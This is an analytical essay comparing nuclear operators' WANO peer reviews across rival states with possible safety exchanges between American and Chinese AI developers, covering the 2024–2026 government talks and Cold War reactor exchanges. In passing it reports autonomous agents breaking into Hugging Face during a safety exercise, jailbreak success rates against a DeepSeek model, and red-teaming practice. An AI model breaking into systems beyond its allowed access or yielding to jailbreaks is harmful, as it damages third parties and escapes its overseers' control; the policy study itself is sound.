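# Nuclear operators' peer review between rival states, and whether American and Chinese AI developers could do the same

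## What operator peer review is, and where US–Chinese talks on AI stand

The companies that run the world's commercial nuclear power plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. It now has more than 125 members, including American, Russian and Chinese operators, with more than 460 reactors between them. WANO is best known for peer review, in which experienced staff from several operators visit another operator's plant, watch how people there work, and report their findings to that operator. An international team carried out the first review in 1992 at the Paks plant in Hungary, and engineers have since reviewed plants across a political divide.

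Frontier developers are companies or laboratories that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The leading ones are American and Chinese. If their engineers examined each other's safety practice, as nuclear operators do, the visits might provide reassurance, meaning conduct by one state that gives a rival good reason to think it less dangerous or less reckless than feared. The visits might also break export controls. Both countries have these laws, which require permission before goods, software or technical knowledge pass to certain countries, organisations or people, and a conversation between engineers can count as passing on technical knowledge.

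### How a review works

A review begins with an invitation from the station. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporozhie plant who joined his first review team in 2013, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 2014 that WANO started peer reviews as a voluntary pilot programme in 1991, but that hosting them had since become an obligation of membership. WANO (2019) dates the obligation to the mid-2000s, with a review every six years. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the association moved towards a four-year interval, according to WANO's *Peer review*. No regulator or ministry orders the visit, and the operator deals directly with WANO.

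Once the station has confirmed the dates, WANO assembles a team of a leader and up to 25 reviewers from member companies. The leader must have reached plant manager or a similar rank and have at least ten years in the industry. Reviewers need five years and a post such as department head or shift manager. They are called peers because they do the same jobs elsewhere. Some always come from abroad, and where possible each regional centre supplies at least one, so that reviewing methods stay consistent across regions and the host hears an independent view.

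About six months before the visit, the station sends the team its plant layout, organisation charts, procedures, testing schedules, self-assessment and analyses of past events. The team leader and a few colleagues also make a preliminary trip. The reviewers therefore arrive with some idea of where to look.

The reviewers stay for at least ten long working days, in practice about two weeks. Kovynev wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that they tour the plant, watch maintenance and other work, observe an operating crew on the simulator, check documents and interview staff, and base their conclusions mainly on what they see people do. The station gives them a counterpart for each subject, who answers most of their questions. The team meets every day to share observations. Language is a serious obstacle, and teams depend on interpreters who can handle technical conversation. The mood is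 also delicate. The rule is that reviewers are partners, not inspectors, but Kovynev admits that nobody who likes their job enjoys having someone else assess it.

The reviewers compare what they see with a written standard, the Performance Objectives and Criteria, which Kovynev likens to a description of an ideal nuclear station. Each objective states the result a good programme should produce, and the criteria supply the detail. WANO warns members against using the criteria as a checklist, since a plant can be excellent in an area without meeting every criterion. The industry wrote the document for all reactor types and all cultures. It covers operational subjects: maintenance, chemistry, radiation protection, training, fire protection, emergency preparedness, and how well the organisation learns from events at other plants. WANO does not advise on design, so an American reviewer at a Russian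 reactor has little need to ask how to build one. This limit is important for the comparison with AI.

Where practice falls short of an objective, the team writes up an "area for improvement", with supporting observations, the actual or possible consequences, and a credible cause. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a guideline on similar reviews of units that have not yet started up, gives the example of a station with no programme for managing reactivity, which determines whether a chain reaction grows or dies away. Teams also record strengths. Before leaving, they go through the findings with the plant's managers to make sure both sides accept the facts, then present the most important ones to the chief executive in person.

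The written report goes to the operator and to WANO's regional centres. Team members do not speak to the press, and WANO tells third parties nothing. Kovynev writes in Nuclear Engineering International that this is because reviewers depend on what ordinary plant staff tell them, and staff who expected publicity would tell them less that was useful. Other operators still learn something, because the regional centre looks for problems that recur across plants and, according to WANO's 2025 guideline, a members-only website holds review results.

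Governments are not in this group. Missions by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, work differently, according to the same guideline. A state requests the mission, its regulator and other authorities receive an independent assessment, and people in the industry can ask for access to a database of results that are no longer restricted. A regulator can draw similar confidence from a WANO review only if the operator chooses to share the results. A foreign government has even less access. Anyone who argues that WANO's reviews reassure rival states has to explain how they do so when the rival never receives the report.

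About two years after the review, a smaller team, often including some of the original members, makes a shorter visit to check whether the operator's corrections have worked. At the Kola plant in northern Russia, specialists from Russia and Ukraine later spent five days rechecking areas that a 2017 review had marked for improvement, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia's Kola plant completes second WANO review*. Between visits, the regional centre offers workshops and technical support missions. WANO is not a regulator, so the pressure to make corrections seems to come from the chief executive's commitment at the exit meeting and from the operator knowing that the reviewers will return.

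WANO has been changing this classic form of the review. When Tom Mitchell handed over the chairmanship to José Gago, he described a new model with more regular contact between WANO and its members and less weight on one full mission every few years, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*. WANO's own history lists a revised set of services in 2023.

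The 2021 review of Russia's Novovoronezh plant shows the scale of a peer review. Twelve WANO experts worked there from 13 to 27 August and covered 12 areas, including maintenance, engineering support, radiation protection and training, according to Rosatom's *The Novovoronezh NPP* (2021), a release by the Russian state nuclear corporation. Maxim Dyrovaty of WANO's Moscow centre led the team. Together its members had 390 years of experience in the industry and had taken part in 335 peer reviews, or roughly 32 years and 28 reviews each. At the exit meeting they praised the openness of the staff, and the Moscow centre's deputy director handed over a certificate confirming that the review had been carried out properly. The certificate did not rate the plant's safety. The detailed report was for the management of Rosenergoatom, the Rosatom subsidiary that operates the station, and the release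 contains none of the findings.

An outsider learns little from hearing a review team called "international", because a genuinely mixed team can still include nobody from the host's main rival. Rosatom called the Novovoronezh team international without listing its members' nationalities. Rosatom Newsletter's *WANO Peer Review Started at Kursk NPP* did list them for a review at another Russian station: 27 experts from Brazil, Hungary, Belarus, Armenia, Iran, Taiwan, Romania, Russia, Ukraine and the Czech Republic. None was American, and most of those countries use Russian-designed reactors.

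### Regional centres, and what WANO is for

Each operator belongs to a regional centre, which organises its reviews, checks the quality of the reports and follows up on corrections. The four centres are in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and an office in London handles governance and oversight.

Moscow has been a full WANO centre since 1989, on the same footing as Atlanta. On 21 February 2019, WANO's members voted to approve a Shanghai branch of the London office. Under the plan in the WANO review of that year, the branch needs a second vote before it can become a regional centre. In May 2026 WANO's *Governance and structure* still listed it as a "support centre".

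The centres are less regional than the name suggests, and Chinese companies are represented through both Moscow and Tokyo. In 2026 the governors for Moscow included Zhang Yi, chairman of JNPC, a Chinese operator whose Tianwan station uses Russian-designed reactors, and the governors for Tokyo included the general manager of CNNP, another Chinese operator. The Governing Board, which sets policy for the whole association, has three members from each centre, plus the chairman, president and chief executive, so Moscow and Atlanta have equal shares of the seats. The head of Rosenergoatom is a governor for Moscow, and the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American industry's own reviewing body, is a governor for Atlanta.

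This structure suits operators in rival states. A Russian company deals day to day with an office in Moscow and an American company with one in Atlanta, so neither has to accept the other country's institutions as its judge. Shared criteria and mixed teams link the offices. An AI equivalent would have to solve the same problem, since it is hard to imagine a Chinese developer submitting to a body in San Francisco, or an American developer to one in China.

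WANO's mission, as stated in its *Our mission*, is to "maximise the safety and reliability of nuclear power plants worldwide" through assessment, comparison, mutual support and the exchange of information. It does not mention diplomacy. The founders' motive was closer to self-interest, because Chernobyl had shown them that an accident at one plant harms every plant. Any calming effect the reviews may have had on relations between states is a by-product. When more than 400 people from 38 countries met in Tokyo for WANO's general meeting in September 2026, the themes were continuous improvement, industry performance and the uses of AI in running plants, and World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026) again described strict confidentiality as the condition on which the reviews operate.

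WANO has no direct link to any state, but some of its largest members do, so exchanges between its operators have never been purely private. Rosenergoatom is part of a state corporation, and China National Nuclear Corporation, which will host WANO's next general meeting, in Shanghai in 2028, is a state company.

### The government talks on AI, May 2024 to November 2026

The US–Chinese talks on AI are between governments, whereas WANO is an association of nuclear operators. The companies that build the models are not parties to the talks, though each government can consult its own country's companies.

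The first round of US–Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and ended without a joint statement. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

AI returned to the leaders' agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who has since been the main American voice on these talks, said that the two sides were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. The discussions came amid a jump in capability. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent described "step function" gains in Anthropic's Mythos model and expected the same from Google and OpenAI, while the Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to patch weaknesses in their software. He did not think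 that the discussions would be happening if China were ahead, and he spoke of writing American practices and values into the rules and then taking them to the world. This differs from peer review, in which the reviewer's own plant is also reviewed.

In late September 2026 Xi came to Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for telling each other about dangerous AI incidents. The United States calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but China calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

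The channel is the most concrete item so far, and much of it remains to be built. Analysts who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, expected the two countries to notify each other of incidents but not to cooperate on technology. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had recently penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put the threshold at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

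Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. A developer would inform its government, which would inform the other government, so engineers at the two companies would not need to talk to each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubted that much more was possible and suggested that the September results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows.

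Bessent went further on 10 November 2026, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning against illusions about the differences between the countries. Testing models before release is the closest thing officials have mentioned to what a WANO team looks at, because it concerns how a developer works and not only what has gone wrong. But Bessent was only stating an expectation, and he did not say who would take part in the exchange. The people who know most about testing frontier models largely work for the developers.

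On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten export controls by further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

The leaders met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This principle is broader than the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons but vaguer, since Bessent did not say what makes a military action major. The Chinese account is even more general.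 Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, in the English wording of Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Neither leader's public remarks suggested that a larger bargain was near. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump, in his APEC speech, called AI almost entirely positive and said the United States opposed any global regulation of it. It adds that the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel. In the interview where he announced the military principle, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

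VOA had reported that the next round of the dialogue would probably take place around the APEC summit. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, as AsiaOne carried it on 21 November, did not mention testing models before release, so it was unclear at that date whether officials had begun to exchange practices for such testing. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to the report, tariffs were the unfinished business for that meeting.

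## Three views on exchanges between American and Chinese AI developers

In 2026, specialists in both countries argued over how much the United States and China should tell each other about AI safety. Some want the two sides to share what they know about testing and safeguards. Others want to withhold that knowledge and widen the American lead, and a third group wants only a modest exchange between government agencies. Almost all have official talks in mind. None of the writers discussed here proposes that developers review each other as nuclear operators do, so readers have to infer their views on such reviews.

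### The case for exchange

An AI model that helped someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid would endanger Americans wherever its developer was based. Christina Knight and Scott Singer, two AI researchers, made this point in Foreign Affairs in April 2026, in an essay reposted as QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). They consider Chinese models more vulnerable to misuse. When US government testers used common jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safety controls, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download gave harmful responses 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models. By this reasoning, an American who helps DeepSeek build better safeguards also protects Americans.

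Knight and Singer would have American and Chinese developers share how they run safety tests but not what the tests contain. Their main example is the red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. Developers could compare how they set up these exercises, how they use other language models in place of human attackers, and how they test a model that browses the web or writes code without supervision. They would not reveal the specific attacks that worked. On safeguards, they would discuss content filters and usage restrictions, which sit outside the model, but nothing that requires access to its inner workings. Nobody would have to hand over a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model.

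Exchange also does not require the two governments to agree on limits. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a July 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Matt Sheehan describes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other does, and contact helps both do it better.

Sheehan accepts that learning to test for a dangerous capability can also help someone learn to build it. This is one form of capability spillover, in which safety knowledge helps its recipient build more capable systems. He weighs the spillover against the safety gain. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. The figures are illustrative, and he does not explain how to measure them. He suggests discussing testing in more general terms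 wherever technical detail looks too risky.

Americans might also learn from these exchanges. Chinese researchers have been inventive with far less computing power, and Sheehan thinks the next advance in testing could as easily come from them. According to Knight and Singer, Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed institute, tested 18 language models for seven kinds of extreme risk in July 2025 and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, adds that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, considered the lab's results similar to his own company's. This is better evidence that the lab is competent than that its work is new, though independent confirmation is useful. Knight and Singer also say that China still lacks the American infrastructure for measuring catastrophic risks,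 and that cooperation is only as valuable as what each side contributes.

Sheehan also wants the exchanges to reassure each side, because leaders who know nothing of the other side's testing will assume the worst and race harder. He argues that people can often tell from conversation, without having to trust promises, whether their rivals have thought seriously about a risk and worked on guardrails against it. That gives them some idea of what their rivals may do next, though he concedes that it does not guarantee those rivals will act.

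Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to exchange experience as frontier models develop. Xiao sees room for agreement on evaluation methods, testing before release and incident reporting, and thinks the main obstacles are political. Researchers need to know that taking part will not make later travel harder or cause trouble for the companies they represent, so Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries. Xiao also cites the break-in at Hugging Face, which defenders reportedly contained with help from an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

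These writers give developers a supporting role. Singer wants the US government to work closely with American companies, partly so that officials do not accidentally reveal trade secrets. Knight and Singer would invite experts from outside government, such as members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab. Sheehan mentions the government dialogue and, for less sensitive subjects, Track II dialogues, which are meetings of experts who do not speak for their governments. He does not mention visits between companies. A WANO-style visit would also be hard to reconcile with the limits in the Foreign Affairs essay, because an engineer who spent two weeks watching another company's red team would see the tricks that Knight and Singer want to withhold.

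### The case for withholding

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, Chris McGuire argues that the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with powerful models. McGuire, who led US–Chinese AI policy under Biden, estimates that China is eight months behind, close enough for its leaders to believe they can catch up. He thinks they therefore treat safety talks as a way to obtain technology. By his account, at Geneva in 2024 American experts described the dangers the two countries shared, while Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls.

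McGuire concludes that neither country should help the other develop advanced AI, just as the United States and the Soviet Union never assisted each other's nuclear weapons programmes. Knight and Singer use the same history for the opposite purpose, recalling that American scientists told the Soviet Union about technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both can be right about the Cold War, because the scientists could explain how to secure weapons without helping the Soviet Union build them. McGuire's argument is strongest where knowledge about AI safety also helps a developer make a better product, as knowing how to make a model follow instructions reliably does.

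He also doubts that China would keep its promises, including any limit on its models, which he thinks nobody could verify. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and Chinese leaders never lived through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which was followed within nine months by the first US–Soviet agreements. These objections matter less for peer review, which requires no promise about capability. But visiting engineers would still need to tell a real testing programme from one staged for them.

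Accusations of copying have hardened this position. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers and so acquires some of that model's ability. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. A White House memorandum issued before the May summit alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign actors based mainly in China, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Anthropic had already accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in February. Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, told The Wire China that Western laboratory leaders also fear commercial espionage.

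Refusing visits would not stop distillation, because a company can copy a model through customer accounts. But the accusations of distillation are still a reason against visits. A company willing to take what it can from outside might well tell its reviewers to look for more to take. And by receiving those reviewers as peers, an American developer would make a firm it accuses of theft look more respectable.

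Anthropic's *2028* (2026) urges Washington to close gaps in the chip controls and punish distillation, and so secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues this partly on safety grounds, saying that when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also thinks Chinese safety practice is poor: only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.

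Yet in the same paper Anthropic supports safety dialogue with AI experts in China "when possible", and adds that it has the best prospects when the American lead is large. Anthropic's willingness matters particularly because it is the only frontier developer in this argument. It does not say whether those experts could include engineers from the companies it accuses, or what its own staff might tell them. Paul Triolo, the consultant who expects an incident channel to deal with runaway agents, wrote in a reply quoted by Domino Theory that Anthropic had not explained how deeper safety engagement would survive the diplomatic effects of "sharper competitive denial". He thought that telling the world Chinese progress depends on loopholes and illicit extraction would make technical dialogue harder.

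Chinese critics question American developers' motives. According to one Fudan University analysis, Anthropic's safety proposals cannot be entirely separated from its need to impress investors and defend its market position. Xiao reports that when Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies after a new round of distillation claims, China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". An American company may believe it is protecting its property, but the Chinese engineers it might one day invite have heard their government describe the same conduct as an attempt to hold them back.

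McGuire would still accept an official dialogue confined to safety. VOA reports that he has since said talks could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. His article does not mention exchanges between developers, but his rule against assistance would presumably cover much of what a visiting engineer could teach.

### The case for governments first

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a July commentary for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want technical experts from government agencies in the two countries to meet often and explain how they assess and reduce three risks. These are cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could cripple critical infrastructure. The experts would compare testing protocols, red-teaming and ways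 of keeping a model inside a safe environment.

These are much the same subjects that Sheehan and Singer would discuss, and MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea of parallel action, but they ask for less. McGuire hopes that talks will one day constrain both countries' models, and Triolo has suggested that the governments define red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas ask too much of governments that trust each other so little. They propose that each side describe its practice, without bargaining, and that the other use what it likes. They point to the 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons, where each government already thought the policy wise and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

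A modest exchange would also leave some subjects out. The two sides would discuss export controls through other channels. China could not ask for access to the strongest American models, a request that has become politically hopeless in Washington; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already refused a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. Americans would not press China to give up open models, which anyone can download and alter. Chinese companies have used such models to spread their technology at home and abroad, and Beijing would see the pressure as an attempt to hold them back. The two sides could still work together to make open models more secure, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

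The preference for officials comes partly from experience with unofficial talks. Brookings and Tsinghua have run a Track II dialogue on AI since 2019. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits it with helping to prepare for the Geneva meeting, but calls for the next conversation to be between governments. Experts can agree on what is dangerous, but they cannot respond to a warning about an attack in progress or commit an agency to act.

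Officials, however, may not know enough, a problem that Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the "expertise-authority gap". Most of the US government's skill in testing frontier models is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examines models under voluntary agreements with the developers and cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. According to Asia Society, China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models.

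The US Energy Department can offer more on nuclear and radiological weapons. Since April 2024 its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested, under Top Secret conditions, whether Anthropic's models could help with such weapons. The Asia Society suggests that technical exchange may be easiest to start on this subject, because neither government wants the knowledge to reach anyone else. Cyber is more sensitive because of Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure. The Asia Society expects it to take at least one or two years to build a layered arrangement, in which expert bodies compare evaluations and diplomats and security officials supervise them.

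Everyone in this debate agrees that the Geneva talks achieved little, but they disagree about why. McGuire blames Chinese intentions. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between American technical people and Chinese diplomats. The Asia Society says that generalists staffed the talks on both sides and that no institution existed to continue them after the American administration changed. The last two accounts differ on whether the American delegation was technical. If poor staffing was the problem, better delegations could fix it, and many of the best-qualified people work for developers.

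Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible subjects for a government dialogue. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six came from AI safety and Track II work. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every subject, though both broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The survey suggests that people with experience of talks with China expect less from them, but it cannot settle the matter because it was small and many of the respondents were Kimmel's own contacts.

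Some advocates of official talks want a much larger agenda. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged the two governments to discuss loss of control over AI models and ways to moderate the speed of development. Chinese writers have been suspicious of American interest in slowing down. When Anthropic called on the major laboratories to slow or pause frontier work, another Fudan University analysis noted that the company had reportedly filed days earlier to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. It added that observers had linked the call to the filing. Kimmel warns that Beijing may see proposals for a training pause as a covert way to contain China's rise.

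MacCarthy and Schonander do not discuss exchanges between developers. They quote Triolo's demand that the talks include "lab-level expertise", but recommend that the technical participants come from government agencies. Kimmel goes slightly further and proposes that both governments formally ask companies and researchers what the talks should cover, while still making the decisions themselves.

### Do tighter chip controls help or harm safety talks?

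People who share a view on safety talks can still disagree about whether to restrict China's access to chips while the talks are under way.

McGuire believes pressure would make the talks work. He estimates that tighter export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, since Chinese firms will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American ones this year. He thinks a Chinese government that saw the gap widening would start to fear American models and accept limits on its own systems in return for modest limits on American ones. It would keep its word because the United States could use its superior models to catch it cheating. Anthropic likewise expects engagement to go better from a position of strength. Bessent also ties the talks to the American lead, but Domino Theory points out that he did not specify what part export controls play in keeping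 it.

Mallaby once agreed and supported the controls in January 2023. He changed his mind after eight days in China, where people kept raising safety unprompted in some 30 conversations about AI. He told The Wire China that the controls were "an act of aggression" and have left China only six months behind. He would not abandon them unilaterally, but he would consider loosening them in return for a safety agreement. He acknowledges that his own Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating, whatever the elite was saying. According to Mallaby, McGuire responds that the chip shortage will hurt China more as models need more computing power.

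Few of the other writers support the trade Mallaby proposes. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal. Sheehan thinks safety work done as a grudging concession would fail, and that Americans should walk away if a trade is all Chinese officials want. MacCarthy and Schonander want chips and safety discussed separately, and add that Americans should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models.

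Chips may be hard to separate from the AI dialogue because influential Chinese writers regard them as part of the same subject. Fudan University describes the chip issue as the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity in the dialogue. Xiao makes the smaller request that neither government impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks.

The United States did so in November 2026, when it issued its rule on overseas data centres just before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The meeting still went ahead. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of it promised more cooperation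 on AI. The account did not mention chips.

So a new control does not automatically end talks between leaders. That is some evidence against Triolo's fear, but Xi had other reasons for warmth, including the hope that Trump would restrain officials who wanted further curbs. Triolo was also worried about contact between engineers comparing test results, which is very different from a promise between presidents. Trump himself seemed to see a risk in new controls. He had put off tougher limits, and he told reporters that one would not want to insult China just before arriving, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The episode did not support McGuire's view either, since no Chinese concession on safety followed the pressure, though he would say that the lead has not yet grown enough to produce one.

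### The questions of fact

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much an American lead is worth, but evidence could settle, or at least narrow, much of it.

The choice between these views depends partly on what the nuclear reviews achieved. Most historical comparisons in this debate are with weapons agreements, such as the hotline, the test ban and the non-proliferation treaty, but operators' reviews are a closer precedent for contact between companies. If Western and Soviet engineers improved each other's plants before their governments trusted each other, and the visits survived later hostility, McGuire's insistence on changing Beijing's incentives first looks less compelling. If the visits depended on better relations between the governments, his argument is stronger.

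It is also unclear whether contact reassures anyone. Sheehan thinks people who have prepared seriously for a danger reveal it when they talk. McGuire would reply that a government seeking technology has every reason to seem serious. Developers face a further step, because engineers who were reassured would still have to convince their own government officials.

Exchanges could also leak sensitive information. Knight and Singer distinguish how to run a test from what the test contains, which is easy to do in an essay but may be harder for specialists who spend days discussing their work. Whether the distinction would hold depends on how closely safety methods and capability are linked, which probably varies by subject.

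The law may limit what developers can exchange. The articles in favour of exchange do not establish whether an American engineer could lawfully explain a testing method to a Chinese colleague. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls off the agenda, but the controls can still apply to what participants tell each other.

The developers would also have to want peer review. In the same paper, Anthropic supports dialogue with Chinese experts and accuses Chinese companies of industrial espionage. On the Chinese side, Xiao describes researchers who need protection from the consequences of just attending a meeting. Neither account shows whether an American or Chinese developer would let a rival's staff into its offices.

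## What reviews between East and West did, 1987 to the 1990s

The American and Soviet governments opened nuclear exchanges between their countries, and operators followed. Specialists from the two countries shared information on reactor safety during the Cold War until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, according to *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors. Talks resumed only after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in 1985. Relations had therefore begun to improve before the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 gave the two sides something urgent to discuss.

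### The state agreement of 1988

Neither side was eager at first. In March 1987 Frederick Bernthal, an NRC commissioner, led a team on a tour of Soviet nuclear sites, including two undamaged reactors at Chernobyl. The team reported that Soviet experts were reluctant to discuss formal cooperation and had agreed only to talk again. Some American officials suspected a trap. Carol Kessler, who worked for the NRC and the State Department, remembered a military officer climbing onto a chair at a meeting to tell the negotiators that they were ruining their grandchildren's lives.

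The return visit that October went better. Thirteen Soviet specialists spent two weeks in the United States, where they visited the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and three power stations, including Three Mile Island, where a reactor had melted down in 1979. Alexander Lapshin, the deputy minister who led them, told reporters that the Soviet Union had to raise its probabilistic risk assessment, the study of how likely different accidents are, to the American standard. Lando Zech, the NRC's chairman, said the visit had made clear that "our accident is their accident". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Experts Laud U.S. Nuclear Safety* reported that American officials said they would consult the State, Energy and Commerce departments before any cooperation began.

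Reagan and Gorbachev jointly called for an agreement in December 1987. Zech and his Soviet counterpart signed it in Washington in April 1988, on the second anniversary of Chernobyl. The memorandum set up a joint committee with ten working groups on safety regulation, operations, research and radiation protection. The United States soon made similar agreements with other Soviet bloc countries.

The working groups exchanged some embarrassing material. Soviet officials handed over dozens of technical papers around the groups' June 1989 meetings. *Additional Document to PDR for US/USSR Joint Coordinating Committee* (Salomon, 1989) listed them for the NRC's public files. They included reports on a standby diesel generator that failed to start at the Zaporozhie plant in Ukraine, the faulty opening of a safety valve at Rovno, and a cable fire at Ignalina in Lithuania only nine months earlier. Soviet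 specialists also gave the Americans comments on the safety analysis for a plant in Texas.

### Two American inspectors at Zaporozhie

In the summer of 1989 the NRC sent two inspectors to the Soviet Union for seven weeks, in the first exchange of its kind. L. J. Callan headed a reactor safety division, and P. G. Brochman was the senior resident inspector at the Clinton power station. Their instructions were to learn how Soviet inspectors made plants follow the rules, explain how Americans did it, and look for practices either country could borrow. They met regulators in Moscow and Kiev, spent about four weeks at Zaporozhie and briefly visited Chernobyl (Callan and Brochman, 1990, *Final Trip Report on Inspector Exchange with the USSR*).

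Zaporozhie had four working reactors, a fifth about to start and a sixth under construction. The Americans toured the plant with the seven resident inspectors from GAEN, the Soviet regulator. They saw several control rooms, the rooms that held the reactor protection equipment, and the inside of three containments, the strong buildings that enclose the reactors. On 20 July they were in the control room when Unit 5 sustained a chain reaction for the first time.

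They also learned of an unsolved safety problem. If a large pipe breaks, water collects in a sump at the bottom of the containment, and pumps send it back to cool the core. GAEN suspected that loose fibreglass insulation would clog the screens over the sump, and made the plant run a full-scale test. The pumps failed within two to ten hours. Tests at other sites gave similar results, and about 33 reactors of the same model were running or under construction.

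Callan and Brochman admired the Soviet inspectors, who could stop work, fine managers and refuse to let a reactor start. These powers went well beyond those of an American resident inspector. GAEN was much weaker at the national level, because the ministries it regulated had to agree to its rules before it could enforce them. Its staff were frustrated that they could not get known design faults corrected.

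The Americans were more critical of how people ran the plant. Operators worked from memory, and the emergency procedures were in a locked cabinet. The visitors saw no checklists or double-checking. Each trainee in effect wrote his own training programme. The plant had no simulator, although it was buying one from an American company. When something went wrong, investigators tended to stop once they had found the "guilty party", which left faults in training or procedures uncorrected. WANO's reviewers later looked at the same subjects.

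Callan and Brochman had recommendations for both regulators. They thought GAEN should be able to penalise organisations as well as individuals. They wanted the NRC to study how Zaporozhie kept its workers' radiation exposure so low, at about 20 person-rem a year per reactor, though they noted that Soviet methods of measuring doses seemed less sophisticated.

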